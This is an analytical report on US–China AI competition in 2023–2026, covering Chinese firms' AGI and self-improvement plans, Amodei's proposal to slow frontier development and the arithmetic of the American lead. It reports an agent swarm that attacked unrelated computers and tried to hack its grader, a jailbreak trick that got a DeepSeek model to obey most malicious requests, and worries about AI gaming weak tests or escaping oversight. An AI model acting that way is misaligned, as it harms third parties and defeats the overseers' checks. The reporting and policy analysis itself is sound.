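This loop would be the best hope for a country that leads in adoption but not at the frontier. In the simulations, it produced only two of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps by itself. Another 80 came from a leader reinvesting its income in computing hardware, which is difficult for China while it is short of advanced chips. Qian gives reasons to think that β is low for China as well. Its big platforms keep their data closed to outsiders, and its companies have little incentive to share data. Developers also get more of their recent gains from the later stages of training, which require specialised data that everyday use doesn't readily supply. CSIS is more hopeful and thinks heavy use could produce advances in narrow fields.

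The timing of a response matters a great deal in the model. If a follower waits until the leader is five times as rich before doing everything it can to restrict the leader's chips and expansion, it prevents a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improvement but in only 12% of the cases with it. A government that believed in rapid self-improvement would therefore want to act early, which is also why critics of racing worry about preventive attacks.

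### From AGI to national power

A government has to turn even a large technical lead into something it can use. In *Superpowers and AGI* (CNAS, August 2026), Jacob Stokes sets out how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges. In his account, AGI would not bring dominance automatically.

Sytsma models how adoption brings benefits through economic growth. Growth can also suffer if a country spends heavily on AGI that arrives late. CSIS notes that, excluding data-centre equipment and software, the American economy grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025, so a loss of confidence in AI could do a lot of damage.

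Military power often comes from civilian technology. In a document on international security, OpenAI observes that general-purpose technologies and economic strength have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons. The marine chronometer, for example, was a navigational aid for merchant ships, but it let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. OpenAI is itself trying to build AGI, but the history it cites fits Ding's theory rather well. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could produce decisive weapons before rivals had time to adopt new technologies.

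A country can also gain influence by supplying others. Cheap Chinese models may win customers in developing countries even if American ones are better. China also refines much of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite, which chipmakers and other manufacturers need. Froman thinks Beijing could use its control of these materials to make future chips much harder to build. An American AGI might eventually find substitutes, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

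### Evidence that would favour each view

In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on how the technology develops. If models keep improving predictably as developers add compute and data, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years and transform the strategic landscape, but he does not assume this will happen.

Ding's view would look stronger if productivity rose most in the countries and industries that use AI most widely, even when others have better models. It would also gain support if companies still took years to reorganise around models that could already do the work. For China, a useful test would compare output per worker in factories that have adopted AI with that in similar factories that have not. The number of certified "AI-empowered" factories is weak evidence of productivity gains.

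The compounding view would gain support if AI took over more of the research at leading American companies and their lead over China then lengthened, but the November 2026 limits on renting chips could also lengthen the lead by themselves. Epoch's late-November estimate of the lag is close to the average since 2023, so there is no clear sign of compounding yet, though the gap in capability can widen while the lag in months stays steady.

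## What Chinese AI companies are aiming for, 2023 to 2026

Beijing's plans are mostly about using AI, but companies build China's best models, and several of their founders say they want AGI. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, set out the evidence as an imagined debate between a believer, who argues that China is racing to reach AGI before the United States, and a sceptic, who doubts it. Believing in AGI here means expecting AI to surpass people at almost every kind of thinking within years. Some of the sceptic's best arguments were about money, and they are less convincing now than they were then.

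### The believer and the sceptic

People who think Chinese policymakers are pursuing AGI cite the Politburo's call in April 2023 for attention to general AI. Sceptics reply that a couple of months later the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase as AI that can do many kinds of task, and said it was still at an early stage. The industry ministry then made general AI a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse. The projects it described were to set up data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, half as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

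A better example for those who believe China is racing to AGI is a February 2025 article in the same newspaper by Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once briefed Xi on AI. He wrote that the world was moving from "weak AI to strong AI" and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. That does sound like a description of a race, but it is one scientist's article, and the ministry's 1,024 chips are better evidence of what officials would pay for.

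After R1 made DeepSeek famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. One sceptic notes that the best seats at the meeting with Xi went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD. Liang had supposedly discussed the government's annual work report with Li, and the report promised wide use of large models and AI phones.

Statements by company leaders better support the idea of a race to AGI. "Our destination is AGI," said Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, wanted to plan for it and lead the world. Robin Li of the search company Baidu, however, said that the best AI at the time was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, had backed away from building its own foundation models, which fits his 2018 argument for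 focusing on implementation.

The investment figures supported the sceptic. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, none of the main Chinese start-ups was valued above $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was valued at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. The Bank of China had promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years, or about $28 billion a year, but that money was for robots, new materials and drones as well as language models. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had invested in the previous decade. That was $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion that Amazon alone spent in 2024.

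The believer and the sceptic also disagree about why no Chinese company had gathered 100,000 chips in one place. The believer blames American export controls. The sceptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them across small clusters, many of them underused, because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring the chips together.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially about the government. It also thought the question was badly framed, since "China" includes both founders who dream of AGI and officials who want practical results. It said its verdict would change if the government or major investors radically concentrated resources and also changed how they talk in public.

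### A dangerous fiction, or two projects at once

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that a US–China race for a decisive advantage was largely fictional, and that believing in it was dangerous because it could make the race real. Amadori and colleagues quote his claim that the race to AGI "that exists is between predominantly US-headquartered companies".

In September 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke brought the argument to a wider audience in The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon and saw today's methods as a promising step that would probably prove inadequate. They also found it unclear whether China's top leaders even wanted AGI as people usually define it. As evidence of what the leaders did want, they cited a 2024 Party resolution on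 reform, which led to a law promising private businesses stronger rights.

CSET replied to a related claim by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, who had praised China for putting applications first. It agreed with them that American companies were too absorbed in large language models, but said China had "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. According to CSET, China is backing several routes at once: language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that link computers to human brains, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists, including Ya-Qin Zhang and Tan Tieniu, think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI.

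The two accounts are closer than they look, because an adviser who thinks language models will fall short can still want AGI and fund other ways to get there. CSET's point also makes it harder to sort Chinese spending into applications and AGI, since a warehouse robot might count as both. But having several research programmes doesn't show that anyone is in a hurry. A government may give a little money to many approaches because it is unsure which will work. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate recalls an earlier state "megaproject" for AI that divided about $300 million among dozens of small projects.

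The embodied route is also slow. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, describes the difficulties. A robot that drops an object or leaves its workspace stops learning until it recovers or somebody resets it. A camera may not show that an object is slipping when the grip looks good. Parts wear out, and a setting that worked last month may no longer be right. A language model practising mathematics has none of these problems, so AGI will probably take longer if it comes through robots. In that case, China's many factories would be an advantage.

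### Alibaba's goal and the AGI-Next meeting

Alibaba is a large, established company with shareholders to satisfy, so its statements about AGI are harder to dismiss as a founder's dream. When it announced its 380 billion yuan plan, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's "ultimate goal" and gave a commercial reason. He reckoned that AGI would be able to do at least 80% of what people can do and that, because wages make up half of the world's output, it would create the world's largest industry. At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025 he went further, describing AGI as a step towards superintelligence, with self-improving AI as the last stage. That same month, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China was not racing. Wu's speech is not evidence against what they wrote about the Chinese state, which is most of their essay, but it is evidence against the idea that only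 American companies had this goal.

Chinese companies that want to build AGI may not have the means to do it. On 10 January 2026, Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a meeting in Beijing called AGI-Next, with leading researchers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent. In ChinaTalk's translation, *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, the researchers speak frankly about why they might not reach AGI first.

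Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. The lower end of that range is close to the published estimates. How companies use their compute may matter more. Lin said OpenAI and others put a huge share of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his team spent most of its own on serving existing customers. If an American company has ten times the compute of a Chinese one and gives half of it to research, while the Chinese company can spare only a tenth, the American company has fifty times as much compute for research. Lin's one consolation was that poor laboratories, unlike rich ones, have to make their software and chips work well together.

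Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, was more worried about Chinese teams' caution. He said that once somebody has shown that a method works, they can reproduce it within months and often do it more efficiently, but far fewer will spend years on a problem that may have no solution, such as long-term memory or continual learning. He attributed this caution to China's economy, business environment and culture. Neglecting such research is a problem for a company that wants AGI, since long-term memory was one of the abilities that the systems of 2025 most clearly lacked.

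Tang Jie's history is a partial exception. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, his laboratory at Tsinghua stopped work in two fields where it was doing well internationally and moved everyone to large models. He told the meeting that AGI was worth the investment precisely because it would not bring quick results.

Overall, the speakers at AGI-Next described companies that would like to build AGI but expected, for the time being, to follow others. This supported the sceptics' view that the companies were not trying to be first, as competitors in a race would be.

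### DeepSeek's expansion

On 25 June 2026, DeepSeek announced that it would try to at least double the size of every department. It wrote in its recruitment notice that "Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI" (translated in *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'*, Hale, 2026). The company hoped to become a "driving force" in creating AGI, according to *DeepSeek on hiring spree* (Xu, 2026).

Perfil's *DeepSeek planea duplicar el tamaño de todos sus departamentos tras nueva financiación*, a Bloomberg story in Spanish, reports that DeepSeek's first funding round was about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), at a valuation of about 350 billion yuan (roughly $52 billion). Outside investors were to supply about 30 billion yuan, and Liang, the founder, put in the other 20 billion himself. He had complained before that Chinese investors wanted quick profits, and providing 40% of the money gives him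 less need to listen to them.

One of the outside investors was a state-backed fund for the AI industry. This is the most direct link so far between public money and a company that says it is building AGI. Its significance depends on the size of the fund's stake and any conditions attached, neither of which is public. The fund may want AGI, or just a share of a famous company whose models Chinese industry already uses.

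DeepSeek's job openings suggest more mixed aims than its slogan does. The June list included product managers, operations staff and people with backgrounds in law, medicine or linguistics. Dinheiro Vivo's *Chinesa DeepSeek prepara vaga de contratações em disputa por talento na IA* interprets this as a move from research laboratory to product company. Xiaomi and ByteDance had also been hiring away DeepSeek's staff, and promising recruits that they will witness the birth of a new era can help attract engineers who have other offers.

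In September DeepSeek advertised about 150 more positions, all in engineering and none in research, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. The state newspaper quotes analysts who see a shift from technical breakthroughs to industrial use, which Beijing also wants. But some of the new engineers will work on the platform that DeepSeek's researchers use, and the head of one of its teams said others are needed because the number of training runs, tests and practice environments for agents is growing. DeepSeek would need the same engineers whether it planned to serve more customers or to train a much larger model.

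DeepSeek is still modest in scale, with a core team of about 150 in early 2025 and more than 300 staff by the time it released V4. Its new funds would cover the rental cost of V3's final training run more than 1,300 times, so chips are probably a tighter limit than money. The American rule on renting compute abroad has tightened that limit further since November 2026.

### Z.ai and "full self-training"

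Zhipu, now trading as Z.ai, made the most specific commitment. On 13 September 2026 it announced that it was raising $5 billion, about $2 billion from new shares and $3 billion from convertible bonds. Business Standard's *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* reports that about 60% of the net proceeds would go to its next generation of GLM models and a "fully self-training system".

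Global Times' *Z.AI raises $5 billion via share sale, bond issuance* gives a fuller version of the company's filing, in which the same 60%, or $3 billion, covers self-improving AI as well as the computers that train models and those that run them for customers. Z.ai could therefore spend most of the money on serving users and still keep its promise. The filing describes the opportunity as general-purpose AI moving on to longer tasks and completing them from start to finish, which is as much a business plan as a plan for AGI.

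The bonds also give Z.ai a strong reason to spend on things that investors will notice by September 2027, when the bonds fall due. Holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, but Yicai Global's *Z.AI Gains as Chinese AI Giant Raises Revenue Forecast* gives a closing price of HK$740 four days after the announcement. If the shares are still below the exchange price when the bonds fall due, most holders will want their $3 billion back.

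Z.ai's managers told investors in August that the next flagship model should be capable of full self-training, carrying out every stage from the first pass over raw text to the final adjustments. 凤凰网's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) reports that they consider the hardest part to be the judgement the model would need to decide when to stop training and to correct its own mistakes. According to the same article, no company has achieved full self-training, and most work in the field still consists of trials or partly closed loops, with people setting the goals.

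Z.ai has one model generate training data by playing against itself, and other models check the data before use. An agent built on GLM-5.3 also improves the software that runs models on Chinese chips, so GLM-5.3 has helped to build the system that serves it to customers. This is useful because Chinese chips are harder to program well than Nvidia's and good engineers are scarce. But faster serving doesn't make a model more intelligent, and it helps with the next model only if Z.ai uses the saved compute for research. By comparison, OpenAI has reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the whole later stage of a smaller model's training from vague instructions, according to ifeng (凤凰网).

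### Chinese work on recursive self-improvement

Other Chinese companies had aims similar to Z.ai's. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, told senior policymakers and investors at the Zhongguancun Forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that she saw an "actionable path" to it. MiniMax's developers wrote that its 2.7 model could run training experiments, update its own memory and use what it had learned in the next round.

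The clearest measured result comes from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where researchers built ASI-Evolve, a system that reads earlier research, proposes a change to a model's design, data or training method, tests it, and uses the outcome to choose the next change. It found a new version of the attention mechanism, the part of a model that weighs which earlier words matter. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, the new version gained 0.97 points on a standard test, against 0.34 for a human design. These figures measure the size of one gain, not the speed of improvement, though the article describes the result as improving almost three times faster. Xu Weixian, one of the researchers, said that people always supply the purpose and the core ideas.

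In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. The paper, by Duan and colleagues, sorts self-improving systems by how much they decide for themselves. Its five stages, as described in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* and *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026), are roughly these:

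1. Execution: the AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers have designed.
2. Strategy: it chooses how to upgrade itself.
3. Experience: it works out what new information or practice it needs.
4. Adaptation: it keeps adjusting after its release.
5. Inherited improvement: it refines the methods used to improve AI and passes them on to its successors.

An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond the task and reaches later systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its own answers doesn't qualify. On this scale, Z.ai's serving agent and ASI-Evolve belong near the bottom, because in both cases people chose the goal and built the procedure.

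Duan and colleagues also distinguish whether a system changes its own way of improving from whether those changes help. A system could rewrite its training methods every week without getting better. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that they treat it as an open question whether gains reliably build up from one generation to the next. A decisive advantage would require gains to build up this way.

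They give no date for any stage. They expect software engineering to reach these stages more easily than robotics or scientific discovery, which weakens the hope that China's robots will provide a short cut. They also want verified test environments where people can check each update before release. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports two more of their worries. The compute needed to develop and test each successor might cost more than the improvement is worth, and an AI might appear to improve when it has only learned to exploit weak tests.

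Outside scientists are divided on how seriously to take this. Peter Bentley of University College London told Live Science that the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself was "nonsense", because a system would also have to improve its hardware and test itself in the real world. Chips and factories do set a limit, but a company can benefit without automating the whole process, and AI that takes over half of the research work could still change who leads. Kayla Blomquist of Oxford has a narrower objection. According to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*, she sees no practical roadmap in the paper, though she thinks it may help people assess the difficulties and dangers.

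Even if the methods work, they use a lot of compute, because each round involves training and testing many candidates. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told CNA that Chinese researchers are very good at getting performance out of scarce hardware, but that the constraints "do still bite". Automation uses more chips, which China is short of, to replace researchers, whom it has in large numbers. Duan and colleagues hope automation will eventually reduce the compute needed as well, but until it does, the American companies should gain more from it.

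By November Tang Jie was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. He also warned that AI able to improve its own development would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). His company had just raised money to build such a system, which gave him a reason to play down the dangers. Some critics dismissed similar warnings from Anthropic as marketing, and his could be marketing too. Whatever the motive, the people closest to this work in China are describing loss of control as a problem they face themselves.

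### How far companies can depart from state priorities

The Chinese government has strong powers to stop companies from releasing products. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and grant a licence. Political favour does not protect companies either. Premier Li Keqiang hosted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but the government later targeted Alibaba in its crackdown on technology firms. Controlling releases does not give the government control over research, though. There is no sign that officials have punished anyone for trying to build AGI, and Luo spoke about self-evolution in front of them.

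The state's influence over chips may matter more. DeepSeek is adapting its models to Huawei's processors, which suits Beijing's wish to depend less on Nvidia, but the work is difficult and takes up engineers' time. A lab interested only in reaching AGI first would use the best chips it could get.

Companies have mostly not had to choose between pursuing AGI and serving the government's goals. An agent that makes Chinese chips run faster serves national self-reliance, lowers Z.ai's costs, and is a small piece of self-improving AI. *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough*, published by the Beijing government, praises the company for relying on efficiency and local talent instead of "brute-force scaling", and for giving its model away. City officials can promote Z.ai for those reasons whatever they think of AGI. The two goals would conflict if a company wanted to move most of its chips from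 serving customers to a single enormous training run, since AI Plus depends on those customers being served. No Chinese company is known to have tried this.

### What has become of the sceptics' case

The case still largely holds for the government. Nothing that DeepSeek or Z.ai announced in 2026 shows a state project to build AGI, and ChinaTalk's proposed test required a radical concentration of resources. The state-backed fund's investment in DeepSeek is a step in that direction, but it is small compared with what American companies spend.

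The argument that Chinese investors don't believe in AGI has fared much worse. The most valuable start-up discussed in the 2025 debate was worth $3.3 billion. By mid-2026 investors valued Moonshot at $35 billion and DeepSeek at about $52 billion, not far below Anthropic's valuation at the time of the debate. Investors' enthusiasm may not last. Z.ai's shares rose from HK$116 in January to HK$2,980 in late June, then lost three-quarters of their value by mid-September. People can also buy shares in an AI company because they expect it to sell a lot of software, whether or not they believe in AGI.

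The founders' goals, however, have hardly changed. Liang, Yang and Tang were talking about AGI before 2026, as the sceptic in the debate admitted. They now have far more money and a method they think might work, so it is no longer accurate to say that only American companies are trying to build AGI, though it is fair to say that the Americans still set the pace. Chinese companies have published plans for full self-training and results for small parts of it, with a fraction of the Americans' compute.

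It is harder to say why they turned to self-improvement when they did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it isn't racing now, and Chow presents the Chinese work as an attempt to close the gap with companies like Anthropic. But Luo gave her talk in March, more than two months before Anthropic's widely read announcement that it was edging closer to recursive self-improvement. Chinese laboratories are also competing fiercely with each other. Tang told AGI-Next that the country's leading models take turns in front, and that on the day Zhipu released GLM-4.5, "we were in front". A company facing that competition would probably automate its research even if nobody in Washington had talked about a race.

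## September 2026: the proposal to slow down and the objection about China

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the leading AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed him, and President Trump rejected the idea two days later. Most of the argument since has been about China. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the American lead will eventually disappear, and a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how soon.

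### From Mythos to the essay

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software by itself and combine them into an attack. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could use the same ability, and the Trump administration, which had promised light regulation, began deciding which frontier models companies could release. ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing" system.

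In June the US government briefly suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's strongest models. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, considered this the first government action with a real global effect on a model developer. Chinese regulators had held up releases for three to six months in 2023, but since then had mostly required a lot of testing and paperwork from companies, largely about political content.

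Tang Jie of Zhipu told Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expected one by February 2027. Those dates imply a gap of eight to ten months after the release of Mythos Preview, slightly longer than the usual gap between the two countries.

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, describes two ways the US–China competition might look in 2028. In one, Washington has tightened the chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, and the American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington has done neither. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster through AI Plus. The paper uses the word "race" but warns that it can wrongly suggest a finish line. It treats adoption as important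 but secondary to having the best models.

Safety is one of the paper's reasons for wanting a long lead. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without enough testing and governments hesitate to regulate, much as in the 2013 race model. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also doubts that they are careful enough. In 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any results from safety tests. When American government testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic did not propose in May that American developers use their lead to slow down.

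### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been speeding up its own development across the industry. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed some of its members to help the group, and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

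He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models are worth studying, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. By "pacing" he means slower growth in capabilities, without a halt to training. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the kind of access that its employees have, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
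2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, including an antitrust waiver, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Aditya Sinha's article in The New Indian Express, describes four levels of the last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the American and Soviet agreements that limited nuclear missiles. Sinha objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions.

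Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In a passage that Qian quotes, he warned that if they slow by more, Chinese projects that have kept going "will pull ahead". He therefore wanted the lead to be "as large as possible", almost the phrase Jake Sullivan had used in 2022. He asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to act against smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and distillation. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026) quotes him as saying he believed these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. The Commerce Department restricted such renting two months later.

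### The American replies

Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Musk posted "Dario is right". The head of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. The New Indian Express points out that none of them named a rate, so they gave up nothing by supporting it. It also reports that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's own AI company had phoned Trump to stop a plan for the industry to regulate itself.

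Some evidence suggests that the companies meant it. Amodei and Altman published further essays on 30 November, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said the slowdown had done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position, according to The Free Press Journal. Amodei also proposed that lawmakers set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

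Trump called the demands for government action a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States (WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins AI wins". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Yet on 8 September, four days before the essay, Bessent had said that Chinese companies copy American models and "can never get ahead of us" (Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). If he was right, American companies could slow down without being overtaken, because Chinese companies would have less to copy.

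### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose the United States leads by L months. Let p be the American pace after a slowdown and c the Chinese pace, both as shares of today's American pace. The lead then shrinks by c − p each month, and China draws level after

L / (c − p) months.

80,000 Hours puts the American lead at six and a half months. If American companies halve their pace and China keeps its current pace, China catches up in 6.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 13 months. If China also slows to 75% of its current pace because it has less to copy, catching up takes 6.5 / (0.75 − 0.5) = 26 months.

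The last column of the table shows how much progress American companies have put off by the time China catches up, calculated as (1 − p) times the number of months.

| Lead (L) | American pace (p) | Chinese pace (c) | Months until China draws level | Months of American progress put off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0 | 1 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 26 | 6.5 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 26 | 13 |
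| 18 | 0.5 | 1 | 36 | 18 |

If China keeps going at full pace, the progress put off equals the American lead, whether the United States slows down gently or sharply. This is Amodei's claim in numbers. But he wanted an extra year or two, and the lead is only about half a year. To get the time he wanted, the United States would need either the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's May paper or a slower China.

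If American companies slowed down, China might well slow down too, without meaning to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist sheltering from the wind behind the leader. They copy the leaders' outputs, learn from them which methods work, and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. The article estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. If China started 13 months behind and kept working at full pace without this help, it would take 13 / 0.5 = 26 months to overtake American companies working at half pace, the same as in the fourth row.

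ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. A large cut in compute would reduce progress less than proportionally, because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. Delaying releases might not shrink the lead. If American companies tested each model for an extra six months before selling it, Chinese companies would also have to wait six months longer to copy it. But Amodei is worried about the growth of capabilities inside the companies, which such a delay would not slow.

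Copying is also becoming harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%, although it expects copiers to find ways around them. Hiding a model's reasoning is less useful in programming, where customers can see the code the model writes and the actions it takes. This is a serious gap because AI research is mostly programming.

The sum leaves out a good deal:

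- Developers may hold their best models back for months before release. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this, which would lengthen the 13 months to 17.
- Neither pace is likely to stay constant. If a Chinese company automated its research and reached a pace of 1.25, China would draw level in less than nine months.
- A single theft of a finished American model could wipe out the lead overnight.
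- The American pace is the pace of its fastest company. One company that refused to slow down would preserve the lead and defeat the purpose.
- Equal models don't give countries equal power. With roughly 16 times as much compute, the United States could run far more copies of a model than China could.

Most of these omissions could shift the answer by months in either direction, so the formula is more useful for showing what the objection depends on than for predicting a date.

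### The Chinese replies

Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, responded on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI globally.

On 9 September, the commerce ministry accused the United States of "pursuing technological hegemony in AI" and trying to monopolise computing power. It was responding to the American security agencies' accusations about distillation (Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*). Some reports, such as Stan (2026), *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quote the statement as a reply to Amodei's essay, which came out three days later. The statement is still a fair guide to what the ministry thinks of the restrictions Amodei asked for.

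Chinese state newspapers attacked Amodei's motives. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". *China Daily* described it as an attempt to hold China back, win favourable policies at home and keep investors excited, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. *China Daily* also compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list. Some Americans were just as suspicious. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was making the case for concentrating power in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public.

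*China Daily* also wrote that the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone. Kendra Schaefer argues in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risks seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also cutting off China's access to advanced chips. Amodei's plan doesn't resolve this problem well, because the restrictions that give American companies time to slow down also give China a reason to distrust them.

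Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned on 13 September that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find software flaws on a large scale, which endangered China's critical infrastructure. This threat gives Beijing a reason to want limits on models with that ability, but also to want one of its own.

The same day, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, published a blog post about AI taking over his work. He wrote that refusing to help would change nothing because other companies would carry on, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control AGI. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that the post got sympathetic coverage in the Chinese press. He was speaking only for himself, but his reasoning is much like that of Americans who say they can't stop because China won't.

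Senior Chinese advisers gave a fuller reply at a forum in Hong Kong, reported in December. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who once briefed Xi on AI and sits on a national advisory committee. He thought regulators should restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute that studies China's AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and keeps innovating, and said companies should have to report accidents.

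Gao's exception could be large, since a system that rewrites its own goals is close to what Amodei fears. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know when a model will cross the limits they set. If so, regulators who wait for a dangerous system to appear may act too late, which is an argument for slowing down earlier.

It is sensible to assume from these replies that China won't slow down voluntarily if the United States acts alone. They are weaker evidence about how Beijing would respond to an offer of mutual restraint, because Amodei's essay combined restraint with measures to hold China back. Sinha makes a related point using the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while its rival races to catch up. In that model, the rival stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply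 does not have that effect. By Sinha's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing accident information with Beijing.

### How much of a lead would be enough?

People in Washington told Qian that stricter controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing AI. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have trailed for the past year, yet Americans keep saying China is catching up. When tests show an American lead, they worry about what the tests might miss, or about China's engineers, electricity and factories. She expects "get ahead first" to become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

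The calculation can account for her objection. A government that wants to keep a reserve of R months can give up only L − R months of its lead. With a lead of 6.5 months and a reserve of three, development could run at half pace for seven months instead of 13. But if the reserve the government considers safe grows whenever the lead does, the slowdown never starts. Amodei's phrase "as large as possible" sets no limit on R, and David Sacks has said of the American lead that "every month counts".

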